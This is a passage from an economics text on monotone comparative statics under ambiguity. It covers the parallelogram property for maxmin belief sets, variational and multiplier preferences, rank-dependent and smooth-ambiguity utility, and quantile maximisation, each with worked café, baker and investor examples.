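The supplement also states that the condition is sufficient when there are just two actions and the higher action's payoff rises with the state while the lower action's payoff falls. The café is a counterexample, because soup has a lower payoff in the higher state and so its worst-case value rises when the highest probability of warm weather falls. Payoffs of this kind also require the mirror-image condition, that each old belief is dominated by some new one. If the lower action's payoff is the same in every state, the original condition is enough.

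In general, the two conditions together don't prevent the choice from falling. In the three-state example, add to the new set the belief that state 3 is certain, along with its mixtures with C. Some new belief then dominates every old one, and every new belief still dominates A. But the added beliefs are too optimistic to be the worst for either action, so the values stay at 13 and 12 and the choice still falls.

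### The parallelogram property

The condition that works links the two sets more tightly. For any belief p in the old set and any belief q in the new one, there must be a belief p∗ in the old set and a belief q∗ in the new set such that

- q dominates p∗,
- q∗ dominates p, and
- p + q = p∗ + q∗, state by state.

Dziewulski and Quah (2021), in *Comparative statics with linear objectives*, call this the parallelogram property because the four beliefs are the corners of a parallelogram. It implies both conditions above, neither of which includes the third requirement.

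In the three-state example, take B from the old set and C from the new one. The only old belief that C dominates is A, so p∗ must be A. Then q∗ must be the belief D = B + C − A, which gives the three states probabilities 0.25, 0.375 and 0.375. Under D, the low action has an expected payoff of 11 and the high action 12. If the new set consists of C, D and their mixtures, the worst-case values are 11 and 12, and the high action remains best. This new set is the old one with 0.25 of probability moved from state 2 to state 3 in every belief. The high action's payoff is 3 higher than the low action's in both of those states, so the difference between the worst-case values stays at 1.

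Dziewulski and Quah (2024) state the main result for actions that are single numbers and convex sets of beliefs over ranked states. V is supermodular in (x,t) for every supermodular payoff if and only if the belief sets satisfy the parallelogram property whenever t rises. Topkis's theorem then implies that the set of best actions rises with t.

To prove sufficiency, take x′ > x and t′ > t. Let p be the worst belief for x at t and q the worst belief for x′ at t′, and find p∗ and q∗ as above. Write E_p for the expected value under p, and let g(s) = u(x′,s) − u(x,s). Since q∗ = p + q − p∗,

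E_p u(x,s) + E_q u(x′,s) − E_p∗ u(x′,s) − E_q∗ u(x,s) = E_q g(s) − E_p∗ g(s).

The right-hand side is at least zero, because g never falls as s rises and q dominates p∗. Therefore

V(x,t) + V(x′,t′) = E_p u(x,s) + E_q u(x′,s)

≥ E_p∗ u(x′,s) + E_q∗ u(x,s)

≥ V(x′,t) + V(x,t′).

The last line holds because p∗ is available at t and q∗ at t′, and V is the lowest value over the available beliefs. Exchanging the beliefs gives the lower bound that was missing when we tried to prove the value theorem for a minimum.

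A geometric argument shows that the condition is necessary. By the earlier formula for expected gains, an expected payoff equals the payoff in the lowest state plus a weighted sum of the probabilities P(s ≥ k), where the weight on each P(s ≥ k) is the change in payoff from the state just below k to k. We can therefore treat a belief as a point whose coordinates are these probabilities, and an action as a list of weights. Supermodularity means that each weight is at least as large for a higher action. The separating hyperplane theorem says that a flat boundary can be placed between two convex sets that do not meet. If some p and q allow no suitable exchange, the theorem gives weights for a lower and a higher action that violate the four-number inequality. From these weights we can build a supermodular payoff for which V is not supermodular.

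As with a single belief, the condition cannot be weakened even if we require only that V satisfy single crossing. If the gain V(x′,t) − V(x,t) falls from v to a smaller number as t rises, we can subtract v from the payoff of every action above x, in every state. The payoff stays supermodular, but the gain now falls from zero to a negative number, which violates single crossing.

If the payoff itself satisfies only single crossing in (x;s), a much larger shift in beliefs is enough. Suppose every state has positive probability and every new belief is above every old one in the monotone likelihood ratio order. If x′ is at least as good as x at t, and p is the worst belief for x there, then

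E_p u(x′,s) ≥ V(x′,t) ≥ V(x,t) = E_p u(x,s).

Athey's theorem then implies that x′ has at least as high an expected payoff as x under every new belief, including the one that is worst for x′. So V(x′,t′) ≥ V(x,t′), and the same steps work for strict inequalities. But this requirement excludes most overlapping sets, such as the ranges 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.4 to 0.95 in the café.

### Which sets of beliefs qualify

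In their earlier work on supermodular value functions, Dziewulski and Quah proved that a rise of the belief set in the strong set order is sufficient. When the states are numbers, first-order dominance makes the set of all probability distributions a lattice. For each k, the meet of two beliefs takes the smaller of their probabilities P(s ≥ k), and the join takes the larger. If the belief set rises in the strong set order, we can let p∗ be the meet of p and q, and q∗ their join. The sum of the two probabilities is unchanged for each k, because the smaller and the larger of two numbers are just those two numbers.

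For example, someone may consider every distribution between a pessimistic bound and an optimistic one possible. If both bounds rise by first-order dominance, the set rises in the strong set order. With two states, this means both ends of the range go up.

The strong set order is not necessary. In the three-state example with D in the new set, the meet of B and C assigns the states probabilities 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125. This belief is not a mixture of A and B, so the strong set order fails, but the parallelogram property holds.

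The same is true if someone knows only the average of the state. Suppose a baker knows only that the number of visitors is between 0 and 100 and averages m. When m rises from 40 to 50, the old set includes the belief p that exactly 40 people will come, and the new set includes the belief q that 0 and 100 are equally likely. The meet of p and q gives equal chances of 0 and 40. Its average is 20, so it isn't in the old set. Dziewulski and Quah show that the parallelogram property still holds. They take p∗ to be a mixture of q and the meet, in proportions that give it the old average, and q∗ to be the same mixture of p and the join. Then p∗ and q∗ have the same sum as p and q, so q∗ has the new average.

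The baker's profit, 3·min(x,s) − x, is concave in the number of visitors s, so the worst distribution puts all the probability on 0 and 100. For the mean to be m, the probability of 100 visitors must be m/100, so the worst-case expected profit from x loaves is x(3m/100 − 1). The baker bakes nothing if m is below 33.3 and 100 loaves if it is above.

The property also holds when we average over circumstances with known probabilities. Suppose two circumstances are equally likely. At a low t, the outcome is 0 in the first circumstance, and either 1 or 4 in the second, with unknown probabilities. At a high t, the outcome in the first can be either 0 or 3, again with unknown probabilities. The strong set order fails for the resulting beliefs about the outcome, as the supplement shows. But the set of possible outcomes within each circumstance rises or stays the same, so we can exchange beliefs within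 each circumstance and then average.

If payoffs increase with the state, we can add to a belief set every distribution that dominates one of its members without lowering any worst-case value. Dziewulski and Quah prove that V is supermodular for every supermodular payoff of this kind only if the enlarged sets still satisfy the parallelogram property.

### Giving weight to the best case

Not everyone who faces ambiguity looks only at the worst case. The α-maxmin rule, which Ghirardato, Maccheroni and Marinacci studied in 2004, values an action at

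α × (lowest expected payoff) + (1 − α) × (highest expected payoff),

where α is between 0 and 1. The parallelogram property is sufficient here too. The highest expected payoff is the negative of the lowest expected value of −u, and reversing the order on actions makes −u supermodular. The theorem for minima therefore shows that the highest expected payoff is supermodular in (x,t). The weighted sum of the two parts is then supermodular as well.

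In the café, the best case for ice cream is b and the best case for soup is 1 − a. The gain from ice cream is again a + b − 1, so α has no effect on the choice. The owner's switch to soup in the second row therefore doesn't depend on pessimism. A complete optimist would switch too, because the optimist also evaluates the two products at opposite ends of the range.

### Penalties in place of a fixed set

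The maxmin rule treats a belief as either possible or impossible. Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini (2006), in *Ambiguity aversion, robustness, and the variational representation of preferences*, allow for degrees. Their rule takes the minimum over all distributions but adds a penalty c(π,t) that is larger for less plausible ones:

V(x,t) = min over all π of [Σ π(s)u(x,s) + c(π,t)].

The maxmin rule is the special case in which the penalty is zero inside Π(t) and infinite outside it.

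Dziewulski and Quah first showed that V is supermodular for every supermodular payoff if the penalty is submodular in the belief and the parameter together. This means that, at any given t, the penalties of the meet and the join of two beliefs add up to no more than the penalties of the two beliefs themselves. It also means that the extra penalty for moving to a higher belief never increases with t, so higher beliefs become relatively more plausible as t rises.

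They later found the exact condition for penalties that are continuous and convex in the belief. For any p and q, there must be p∗ and q∗ related to them as in the parallelogram property, with

c(p,t) + c(q,t′) ≥ c(p∗,t) + c(q∗,t′).

The exchange of beliefs must not increase the total penalty. The earlier proof then goes through with the penalties added to each expected payoff.

Suppose the café owner's penalty for a probability p of warm weather is 5(p − t)², where t is the official forecast. With two states, beliefs form a chain, so the first part of submodularity holds automatically. The second part holds because the cross-derivative of the penalty in p and t is −10. When t is between 0.1 and 0.9, the owner evaluates ice cream at a probability of t − 0.1 and soup at t + 0.1. Including the penalties, ice cream is worth t − 0.05 and soup 0.95 − t, so the owner switches from soup to ice cream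 when the forecast rises above 0.5.

### Doubts about a benchmark

Hansen and Sargent's multiplier preferences are a type of variational preference that is common in macroeconomics and finance, and Strzalecki gave them an axiomatic basis. The decision maker has a benchmark belief π_t but worries that it may be wrong. The penalty is θ times the relative entropy of π with respect to the benchmark,

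c(π,t) = θ Σ π(s) log[π(s)/π_t(s)],

which is zero at the benchmark and grows as π moves away from it. A larger θ means more confidence in the benchmark.

Dziewulski and Quah prove that this penalty is submodular if the benchmark rises in the monotone likelihood ratio order. At a given t, submodularity in the belief follows from the convexity of z log z. For the effect of t, compare a belief q with a belief p that it dominates. When t rises to t′, the extra penalty for q changes by

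−θ Σ [q(s) − p(s)] log[π_t′(s)/π_t(s)].

The logarithm rises with the state, so its expected value under q is at least its expected value under p, and the whole expression is zero or negative. V is therefore supermodular in (x,t) whenever the payoff is supermodular.

We can see the role of the likelihood ratio more directly by solving the minimisation. The worst belief gives each state a probability proportional to π_t(s)e^(−u(x,s)/θ), and the value is

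V(x,t) = −θ log Σ π_t(s)e^(−u(x,s)/θ).

Maximising V is thus the same as maximising the expected value of −e^(−u/θ) under the benchmark. This function increases with u, so it satisfies single crossing in (x;s) whenever u does. By Athey's theorem, the best action then rises with t even if u satisfies only single crossing. The cardinal result assumes more about u, but it lets us subtract costs from V afterwards.

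First-order dominance between benchmarks is not enough, even for a supermodular payoff. Let θ = 1 and consider:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low action | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| High action | −0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Benchmark at low t | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Benchmark at high t | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |

The gains from the high action in states 1, 2 and 3 are −0.2, 1 and 1. Someone who fully trusted the benchmark would expect to gain 0.28 from the high action at both values of t. Under multiplier preferences, the high action is better than the low action at the low t (0.13 against 0) but worse at the high t (0.28 against 0.42). At the high t, the payoff in state 3 is so large that the worst-case belief shifts further towards state 1, where the high action does worse than the low one.

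### Investing, saving and advertising

Suppose, as before, that an investor puts x of a wealth m into a risky asset and the rest into a safe one. Under ambiguity, the worst belief depends on the sign of x, because low returns hurt an investor who holds the asset and high returns hurt one who has sold it short. Since the payoff can rise or fall with the state, we need the general theorem. Dziewulski and Quah conclude that if utility is concave with relative risk aversion below 1, and the belief set rises in the parallelogram sense, the best investment rises or stays the same. The result covers maxmin and α-maxmin investors, and investors with variational preferences if the penalty satisfies the condition above. It uses the bound on risk aversion only to make the payoff supermodular, so the earlier extension to more risk-averse investors over a limited range of final wealth also applies.

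Logarithmic utility, with relative risk aversion of exactly 1, also makes the payoff supermodular and gives a simple solution. Suppose m is 100, the safe asset returns 1 per unit, and the risky asset returns 2 with probability p and nothing otherwise. With a single belief, the best investment is 100(2p − 1). If p can lie anywhere from a to b, a maxmin investor buys 100(2a − 1) when a is above one half, sells 100(1 − 2b) short when b is below one half, and otherwise stays out of the risky asset:

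| Probability of success | Best investment |
|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.4 to 0.45 | −10 |
| 0.4 to 0.95 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.95 | 20 |

The second row has a higher minimum than the first, but the investor sells short because the maximum has fallen below one half. The minimum and maximum each rise or stay the same from the first row to the third and from the third to the fourth, and the investment does not fall in either step.

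Saving shows the difference between being better off and choosing more. Someone with income m now and an uncertain income s next period saves x, which earns interest at the rate r, and has the payoff

u(m − x) + βu(x(1 + r) + s).

Higher future income always raises this payoff, so the person is better off if every new belief about income dominates some old one. If u is concave, higher future income also lowers the return to saving, so the payoff is supermodular in −x and s. We need the stronger parallelogram property to conclude that saving does not rise for any such payoff.

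In a third application, the decision maker chooses t as well as x. A firm chooses output x at unit cost c and advertising t at unit cost a. Advertising raises the set of beliefs about demand in the parallelogram sense. The price is 1, and the firm must meet any demand beyond x by producing extra units later, at a cost that starts at zero and is increasing and convex in their number. The gain from producing more in advance never falls as demand rises, so the payoff is supermodular. Dziewulski and Quah subtract cx + at from the worst-case payoff. The result is still supermodular in (x,t), so if either unit cost falls, the firm produces and advertises at least as much as before.

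### Several components and several periods

The theorem applies to an action that is a single number. If the action has several components, taking the worst case can make them substitutes even when the belief set never changes. Suppose a fair will either pay a bakery a fixed fee of 1 or let it sell its goods. The bakery can bring bread, cakes or both, and each sells for 1. The payoff is supermodular in the two products and the state, with selling as the higher state. But a bakery that regards every probability of selling as possible values either product alone at 1 and both together also at 1, before costs.

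If bread costs 0.5 to make and cakes cost 0.4, this baker makes only cakes. If the cost of bread falls to 0.3, the baker makes only bread. Under any single belief, the decision about cakes would not depend on the cost of bread.

Choices over time raise another problem. The earlier method for dynamic programming calculates the value of a decision from the value of the next one. A maxmin decision maker with a set of beliefs about the whole future cannot always do this, because the worst belief about entire paths may not combine the worst beliefs for each period. The method works if the beliefs are rectangular, a condition due to Epstein and Schneider. In the version here, the set of beliefs about the next state s′ depends only on the current state s, and a belief about the future can combine any members of these one-period sets. The highest total payoff then satisfies

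v(x,s) = max over y of {u(x,s,y) + β × lowest expected v(y,s′)},

where x is last period's action and y is the new one.

Dziewulski and Quah extend Hopenhayn and Prescott's result to this equation. They assume that actions and states are single numbers, that u is jointly supermodular, that the available combinations of x, s and y form a lattice, and that the set of beliefs about s′ rises with s in the parallelogram sense. By the main theorem, if v on the right-hand side is supermodular, so is its lowest expected value. The rest of the earlier argument then applies under the same continuity and boundedness conditions, so the set of best actions rises with both x and s.

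One application is a firm that starts each period with capital x and earns revenue that is supermodular in capital and the state of the market. A fraction δ of the capital survives to the next period, so reaching y requires investing y − δx, which costs c(y − δx). The supplement requires c to be concave, but c must be convex for the payoff to be supermodular in x and y, because the cross-derivative of −c(y − δx) is δc″. With that correction, a firm with more capital, or one in a better market, carries at least as much capital into the next period, just as a firm with a single belief would.

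## Distorted probabilities, second-order averages and quantiles

The maxmin rule replaces a single belief with a set of beliefs. Other alternatives to expected utility keep one belief about the state but distort its probabilities, average in two stages, or use a quantile instead of an average. Each changes what we must assume about the payoff u(x,s) to conclude that the best action rises.

### Weights that depend on rank

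Under rank-dependent utility, the weight on an outcome depends on its probability and on how it ranks among the other outcomes of the same action. A weighting function w, which never falls and has w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1, converts the probability of getting at least a certain outcome into a decision weight. If an action can give utilities y₁ < y₂ < … < yₙ, its value is

y₁ + (y₂ − y₁)·w(P(at least y₂)) + … + (yₙ − yₙ₋₁)·w(P(at least yₙ)).

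If w(p) = p, this is expected utility. If w(p) = √p, a 25 per cent chance of the best outcome gets a weight of 50 per cent, so the person is an optimist. If w(p) = p², the same chance gets a weight of about 6 per cent, so the person is a pessimist.

Suppose the payoff of every action rises with the state, as the baker's profit rises with the number of visitors. The outcomes of each action then have the same order as the states, and the objective is

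V(x,t) = u(x,1) + Σ [u(x,k) − u(x,k−1)]·w(P_t(s ≥ k)),

where the sum runs over the states k from 2 upwards. This is the ordinary expected payoff under a distorted belief, in which state k or higher has probability w(P_t(s ≥ k)). If beliefs rise by first-order dominance, none of these distorted probabilities falls. So if u is supermodular in (x,s), V is supermodular in (x,t), whether the person is an optimist or a pessimist. A similar argument works if every payoff falls with the state.

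Quiggin (1991), in *Comparative Statics for Rank-Dependent Expected Utility Theory*, showed that a major class of results extends from expected utility to rank-dependent utility, but not to smooth preferences in general. Quiggin's explanation is that rank-dependent utility still keeps probabilities and utilities separate. According to *The preservation of multivariate comparative statics in nonexpected utility theory* (1994), predictions made without that separation can differ from those of expected utility even when they depend only on local utility functions, which approximate a person's preferences near a given distribution.

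The argument fails if different actions rank the states differently. Let w(p) = √p, and suppose the high action costs 3.05, which the table has already subtracted:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low action | 0 | 1 | −5 |
| High action | −3.05 | −2.05 | 1.95 |
| Gain from the high action | −3.05 | −3.05 | 6.95 |
| Old belief | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |
| New belief | 0.64 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

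The payoff is supermodular and the new belief dominates the old one. Under either action, the outcome improves by 1 in the event, of probability 0.11, that moves from state 1 to state 2. State 2 is the best state for the low action, so the move adds w(0.11), or 0.33, to that action's value. For the high action, state 3 is better than state 2, so the move adds only w(0.36) − w(0.25), or 0.10. The high action's advantage over the low action therefore falls from 0.12 to −0.11.

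Pessimists can make the same kind of switch. With w(p) = p², let the low action pay (5, 0, 1) and the high action pay (−5, 0, 1) plus 2.53 in every state. If beliefs move from (0.25, 0.75, 0) to (0.25, 0.64, 0.11), the high action goes from 0.03 ahead to about 0.03 behind. But with only two states, the best action never falls for this reason, even if the actions rank the states differently.

If u satisfies only single crossing, a common ranking of the states is not enough to ensure that the optimal action rises, even when beliefs rise in the likelihood-ratio order. For example, with w(p) = √p, let beliefs move from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (0.2, 0.2, 0.6). The likelihood ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 3, but the ratios of the distorted probabilities are 0.47, 0.37 and 1.73, which fall before they rise. If the low action pays (1, 2, 10) and the high action pays (0, 2.75, 10.01), the high action's value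 minus the low action's falls from 0.025 to −0.008.

Anyone who holds a positive amount of a single risky asset is better off when its return is higher, so all such investments rank the states alike. The earlier result on first-order improvements in the return therefore still holds when relative risk aversion is at most 1. Results that depend on a special kind of shift may not. In *Comparative statics tests between decision models under risk*, Ormiston and Schlee identify a change in the return that makes every risk-averse expected-utility investor invest more but makes some risk-averse rank-dependent investors invest less.

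Rank-dependent utility can also be used without known probabilities, by giving a weight directly to each set of states. Economists usually call this version Choquet expected utility. As Wakker (1996) explains, if probabilities are known and choices respect stochastic dominance, these weights are a nondecreasing function of probability. For actions that rank the states alike, the argument requires only that the weight on each set of the form "state k or higher" does not fall as t rises.

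### Transformations outside and inside the average

Applying a strictly increasing function φ to the whole of V only rescales it and leaves the best action unchanged, but applying φ to the payoff in each state before averaging can change the best action, because it changes the relative sizes of gains and losses. If φ is concave, the person becomes more risk-averse, so we can treat risk aversion as the parameter and ask how the best action moves with it.

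Pease and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Playing It Safe*, answer this without fixing a belief. They call action a safer than action b if every person who prefers a to b still prefers it after becoming more risk-averse, whatever that person believes. Suppose a pays more than b in state 1 and less in state 2. Then a is safer exactly when both of its payoffs lie between b's:

b₁ ≤ a₂ and a₁ ≤ b₂.

With more states, this must hold for every pair consisting of a state where a pays more and a state where b pays more.

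The condition is sufficient because φ increases a's advantage in state 1 relative to its disadvantage in state 2. Applying φ multiplies the advantage by φ's average slope between b₁ and a₁, and the disadvantage by its average slope between a₂ and b₂. The first interval lies lower on the scale than the second, and a concave function is steeper at lower values, so the first slope is larger.

The condition holds for a lower action a and a higher action b if payoffs rise with the state and satisfy single crossing. Then a has a higher payoff than b in a low state and a lower payoff in a high one, so b₁ < a₁ ≤ a₂ < b₂. Greater risk aversion therefore lowers the best action or leaves it unchanged under every belief.

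The baker's profit has these properties. If there will be either 45 or 70 visitors, baking 45 loaves earns 90 for certain, while baking 70 earns 65 or 140. A risk-neutral baker bakes 70 if the chance of 70 visitors is at least 33 per cent. A baker whose utility is the square root of profit does so only if the chance is at least 38 per cent.

Payoffs that fall with the state can reverse the conclusion. Suppose soup earns 2 on a cold day and 0 on a warm one, while ice cream earns 0 on a cold day and 1 on a warm one. Ice cream is still the higher action, but it is also safer, because its payoffs lie between soup's. A café owner who becomes more risk-averse may therefore switch from soup to ice cream.

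Pease and Whitmeyer connect their condition to an older result about lotteries, which Jewitt and others proved for known probabilities. Each lottery has a graph showing, for each amount of money, the probability of receiving no more than that amount. If lottery A's graph crosses lottery B's once, from below, then anyone who prefers A still prefers it after becoming more risk-averse. One action is safer than another exactly when the lotteries they produce have this property under every belief.

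### Loss aversion

Loss aversion is also a transformation inside the average. In its simplest form, a person compares each outcome with a reference point, counting each unit above it as 1 and each unit below it as λ, where λ is greater than 1. Raising λ applies a concave transformation to this utility, so the previous result holds. If the baker's reference point is a profit of 90, baking 70 loaves brings a gain of 50 or a loss of 25. Baking 70 is worthwhile if the chance of a busy day is at least λ/(λ + 2), which rises from one third to one half as λ goes from 1 to 2.

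The reference point itself has no such consistent effect. With λ = 2, the baker needs these chances of a busy day to bake 70 loaves:

| Reference profit | Minimum chance of a busy day |
|---|---|
| 65 or less | 33% |
| 90 | 50% |
| 140 or more | 33% |

At the lowest reference points every outcome is a gain, and at the highest every outcome is a loss, so the kink at the reference point makes no difference. A baker who expects a busy day with probability 0.4 bakes 70 loaves, then 45, then 70 again as the reference point rises, so single crossing fails in both directions. *Weak and strong monotone comparative statics* applies its ordinal conditions to choice under loss aversion, among other settings.

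### Averaging over models

The smooth ambiguity rule, which Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji proposed in 2005, averages twice. The decision maker considers several models, each of which gives a probability distribution over the states. Let U(x,m) be the expected payoff of action x under model m, and let μ_t(m) be the probability that m is the right model. The objective is

V(x,t) = Σ μ_t(m)·φ(U(x,m)),

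where the sum runs over the models. If φ is linear, this is expected utility. If φ is concave, the decision maker dislikes uncertainty about which model is right.

If a higher t raises beliefs about the models by first-order dominance, V is supermodular in (x,t) whenever φ(U(x,m)) is supermodular in (x,m). For smooth functions, with m treated as a continuous variable, the test is

φ′·U_xm + φ″·U_x·U_m ≥ 0.

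Supermodularity of U makes the first term nonnegative. If higher models are better, so that U_m is positive, and φ is concave, the second term is negative wherever a higher action raises the expected payoff. The extra payoff matters less under a better model because the expected payoff is already high there.

For example, let φ be the square root, and suppose three models give these expected payoffs:

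| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low action | 9 | 16 | 100 |
| High action | 4 | 25 | 110.25 |
| Gain in expected payoff | −5 | 9 | 10.25 |
| Gain after taking square roots | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |

If beliefs about the models move from (0.4, 0.6, 0) to (0.4, 0, 0.6), the high action's average gain in expected payoff over the low action rises from 3.4 to 4.15. But its average gain in the square root of expected payoff falls from 0.2 to −0.1, so the decision maker switches to the low action.

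The ordinal theory still gives a prediction here if beliefs about the models shift in the likelihood-ratio order. Since φ is increasing, φ(U) satisfies single crossing in (x;m) whenever U does. Athey's theorem, applied to models instead of states, then shows that V satisfies single crossing in (x;t), however concave φ is. U satisfies single crossing if u is supermodular in (x,s) and each model first-order dominates the one below it.

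### When more ambiguity aversion means more investment

Investors who are more averse to ambiguity usually, but not always, hold less of an ambiguous asset (Gollier 2009, *Portfolio choices and asset prices*). In the earlier portfolio problem, let α be the amount in the risky asset, and let the safe asset return 1 per unit. Gollier assumes that u and φ are increasing and concave, and that the risky asset's excess return over the safe one, averaged across all the models, is positive. One investor is more ambiguity-averse than another if the first's φ is a concave transformation of the second's.

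At the best investment, the slope of the objective is zero:

Σ μ(m)·φ′(U(α,m))·U_α(α,m) = 0.

This is also the condition for an expected-utility investor who weights each model m in proportion to μ(m)φ′(U(α,m)). Making φ more concave shifts these weights towards models with lower expected utility, in the likelihood-ratio order, so ambiguity aversion acts like pessimism about the models. But the optimal investment is not necessarily smaller under a worse model.

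In Gollier's counterexample, the investor has wealth of 2 and values each unit of final wealth at 1 up to 3 and at 0.3 beyond that. There are two models of the excess return:

| | Possible returns (probabilities) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −1 (0.2), −0.25 (0.15), 0.75 (0.35), 1.25 (0.3) | 5% |
| Model 2 | −1 (0.2), 0 (0.2), 1 (0.6) | 95% |

Both models have an average return of 0.4, but model 1 is riskier. An ambiguity-neutral investor invests 1. If φ has constant absolute ambiguity aversion of 50, the best investment is 1.204, and it approaches 1.333 as this aversion grows without limit.

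This happens because single crossing between investments and models fails. Raising the investment from 1 to 1.333 raises expected utility under the worse model from 2.348 to 2.393 and lowers it under the better model from 2.400 to 2.393. If we treat the models as the states, the larger investment is the safer action, because it protects the investor against being wrong about the model, even though it is riskier under each model.

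Gollier gives three conditions under which greater ambiguity aversion never increases the investment:

- First-order dominance ranks the models, and relative risk aversion is at most 1.
- The models differ only in risk, in the sense of Rothschild and Stiglitz, and relative prudence, −zu‴(z)/u″(z) at wealth z, is between 0 and 2.
- Each model is better than the one below it both for every risk-averse person (second-order dominance) and in the sense that every risk-averse expected-utility investor would invest at least as much (central dominance).

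Gollier finds the bound on risk aversion unconvincing, because economists usually assume values above 1. The third condition restricts the models instead. If the models rise in the likelihood-ratio order, the condition holds and the result applies to any increasing and concave u.

A standard special case has an exact solution. Suppose returns are normal with variance σ² and an unknown mean, and beliefs about the mean are normal with mean M and variance σ₀². If absolute risk aversion is a constant A and relative ambiguity aversion is a constant γ, the best investment is

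α∗ = M / [A(σ² + (1 + γ)σ₀²)],

which falls as γ rises. The decision to enter the market at all is simpler. If participation has a fixed cost, greater ambiguity aversion lowers the certainty equivalent of every investment, so it can only discourage participation. Gollier regards the counterexample as a rare case, comparable to a Giffen good, which people buy more of when its price rises.

### Better payoffs instead of better beliefs

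So far, beliefs or attitudes have changed while payoffs stayed fixed. Suppose instead that an option now pays more in some states and no less in any. Ghili and Klibanoff (2021), in *If It Is Surely Better, Do It More?*, ask whether a person who can mix this option with another then puts at least as much weight on it as before. A person who maximizes expected utility always does.

One of their applications is a sales agent who chooses the probability α of working on one prospect instead of another. Here is a stripped-down version. Exactly one prospect will buy, and the agent thinks it equally likely that either of two models is right, each of which is certain about which prospect it is. A sale to the first prospect is worth v to the agent, and a sale to the second is worth 1. The agent maximises

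½φ(αv) + ½φ(1 − α).

If relative ambiguity aversion, −zφ″(z)/φ′(z), is a constant θ, the solution is α/(1 − α) = v^((1−θ)/θ). When v is 1, the agent works on each prospect with probability one half. When v rises to 2, the probability of working on the first prospect becomes:

| Attitude to ambiguity | Probability of working on the first prospect |
|---|---|
| θ = 0.5 | 67% |
| θ = 1 | 50% |
| θ = 2 | 41% |
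| Maxmin | 33% |

An agent who is very averse to ambiguity wants the same expected payoff whichever model is right. A higher commission on the first prospect lets the agent achieve this with less work on that prospect.

Under the model in which the first prospect buys, the expected payoff is U = αv. The general test uses the cross-derivative of φ(U) in α and v, which is φ′(U) + Uφ″(U) and is nonnegative exactly when relative ambiguity aversion is at most 1. Ghili and Klibanoff prove that under this bound the person never puts less weight on an improved option, whatever their beliefs about the models, if utility can take any value from zero upwards and φ is increasing, concave and twice continuously differentiable for positive values. If relative ambiguity aversion exceeds 1 at any point, some beliefs lead the person to put less weight on an improved option.

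Maxmin preferences pass Ghili and Klibanoff's test only if they coincide with expected utility. This is consistent with the parallelogram result, which holds payoffs fixed and raises the set of beliefs. Ghili and Klibanoff also note that pessimistic rank-dependent investors with concave utility must sometimes hold less of an asset after it improves. For example, let w(p) = p² and let utility be linear. Suppose there are two equally likely states and two assets, one paying 1 only in the first state and the other paying 1 only in the second. The investor splits the money equally. If the first asset's payment rises to 1.2, its share falls to about 45 per cent, because the investor still prefers to receive the same amount in both states.

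### Predictions without knowing beliefs or utility

In *Comparative Statics for the Subjective*, Whitmeyer (2025) asks which changes in monetary payoffs lower the best action for every belief and every increasing, concave and continuous utility function. There are finitely many actions, ordered by single crossing. Their payoffs rise with the state, and no action is at least as good as another in every state. The change must preserve the ranking of actions in each state and the ranking of states for each action.

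Suppose there are two actions, a lower one a and a higher one b. Take any state 1 in which a pays more and any state 2 in which b pays more, and mark the new payoffs with a prime. The best action falls or stays the same for everyone if and only if, for every such pair of states,

1. b₁′ ≤ b₁, so the higher action does not improve in the bad state;
2. a₂′ ≥ a₂, so the lower action does not get worse in the good state; and
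3. [min(a₁′,a₁) − b₁′]/(a₁ − b₁) ≥ (b₂′ − a₂′)/[min(b₂′,b₂) − a₂].

If a does not improve in the bad state and b does not get worse in the good state, the third condition requires a's lead in the bad state to grow by at least as large a factor as b's lead in the good state does.

The first condition is surprisingly strict. Let a pay 5 in the bad state and 6 in the good state, and let b pay 0 and 20. Now change b's payoffs to 1 and 7, so that b loses 13 in the good state and gains only 1 in the bad state. Suppose someone thinks the good state has probability 0.85, and values the first unit of money at 100 and each further unit at 1. This person chooses a before the change (104.9 against 101.2) and b after it (105.1 against 104.9), because b now pays the highly valued first unit in the bad state too.

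With more than two actions, it is sufficient that every pair satisfies the three conditions. Whitmeyer also derives a necessary condition, which applies to any two states and the actions that no other action weakly dominates in those states. In the lower state, the payoff to each of these actions except the lowest must be no higher than before. In the higher state, the payoff to each of them except the highest must be no lower than before.

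This rules out many ordinary changes. Giving someone more wealth raises every payoff in every state, so its effect on the choice depends on the person's utility and beliefs. The same is true of a shift in a monopolist's demand or costs. But if a risky asset's losses grow by a larger factor than its gains, no risk-averse investor with a positive holding will want to hold more.

Whitmeyer also concludes that the demand for insurance must rise if the price per unit falls and the possible loss does not. This is correct when the only choice is between full coverage and none, but not when partial coverage is available. A lower price then improves a partly insured person's position in the bad state, which violates the necessary condition. Suppose someone faces a 10 per cent chance of losing 10, can buy 0, 5, 8 or 10 units of coverage, and minds each unit of loss beyond 6 twenty times as much as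 the others. When coverage costs 0.5 per unit, this person buys 8 units, which keeps the total loss to 6. When it costs 0.2, 5 units are enough to keep the loss to 6, so demand falls.

Slightly stronger conditions work for a much broader class of preferences, including maxmin, variational and smooth ambiguity preferences with concave u and φ. Whitmeyer assumes that preferences are complete, transitive and convex, and that they favour an action that pays more in every state. Convexity means that a mixture of two actions is at least as good as the worse of them. It is then enough that either b′ = b or b pays more in every state than some mixture of a and b′, and that either a′ = a or a′ pays more in every state than some mixture of a and b′.

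To prove this, suppose someone prefers a to b, and assume for contradiction that they also prefer b′ to a. Then any mixture of a and b′ is at least as good as a. Since b is better than one such mixture, b is better than a, which is a contradiction. So a is at least as good as b′, and any mixture of the two is at least as good as b′. Since a′ pays more than one of these mixtures, a′ is better than b′. If b′ = b or a′ = a, the corresponding step is immediate.

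### Choosing by a quantile

Under quantile maximisation, a person judges each action by one point in its distribution of payoffs, such as the median. For a number τ between 0 and 1, the τ-quantile is the smallest payoff y such that the probability of getting y or less is at least τ. Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, derived this rule from axioms about preferences. Under the central axiom, each action has a pivotal event, and changing the outcomes elsewhere doesn't affect how the action is ranked as long as outcomes better than the pivotal one stay better and worse ones stay worse.

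If u rises with s for every action, the τ-quantile of the payoff is the payoff at the τ-quantile of the state. Writing q(t) for that state, the objective is

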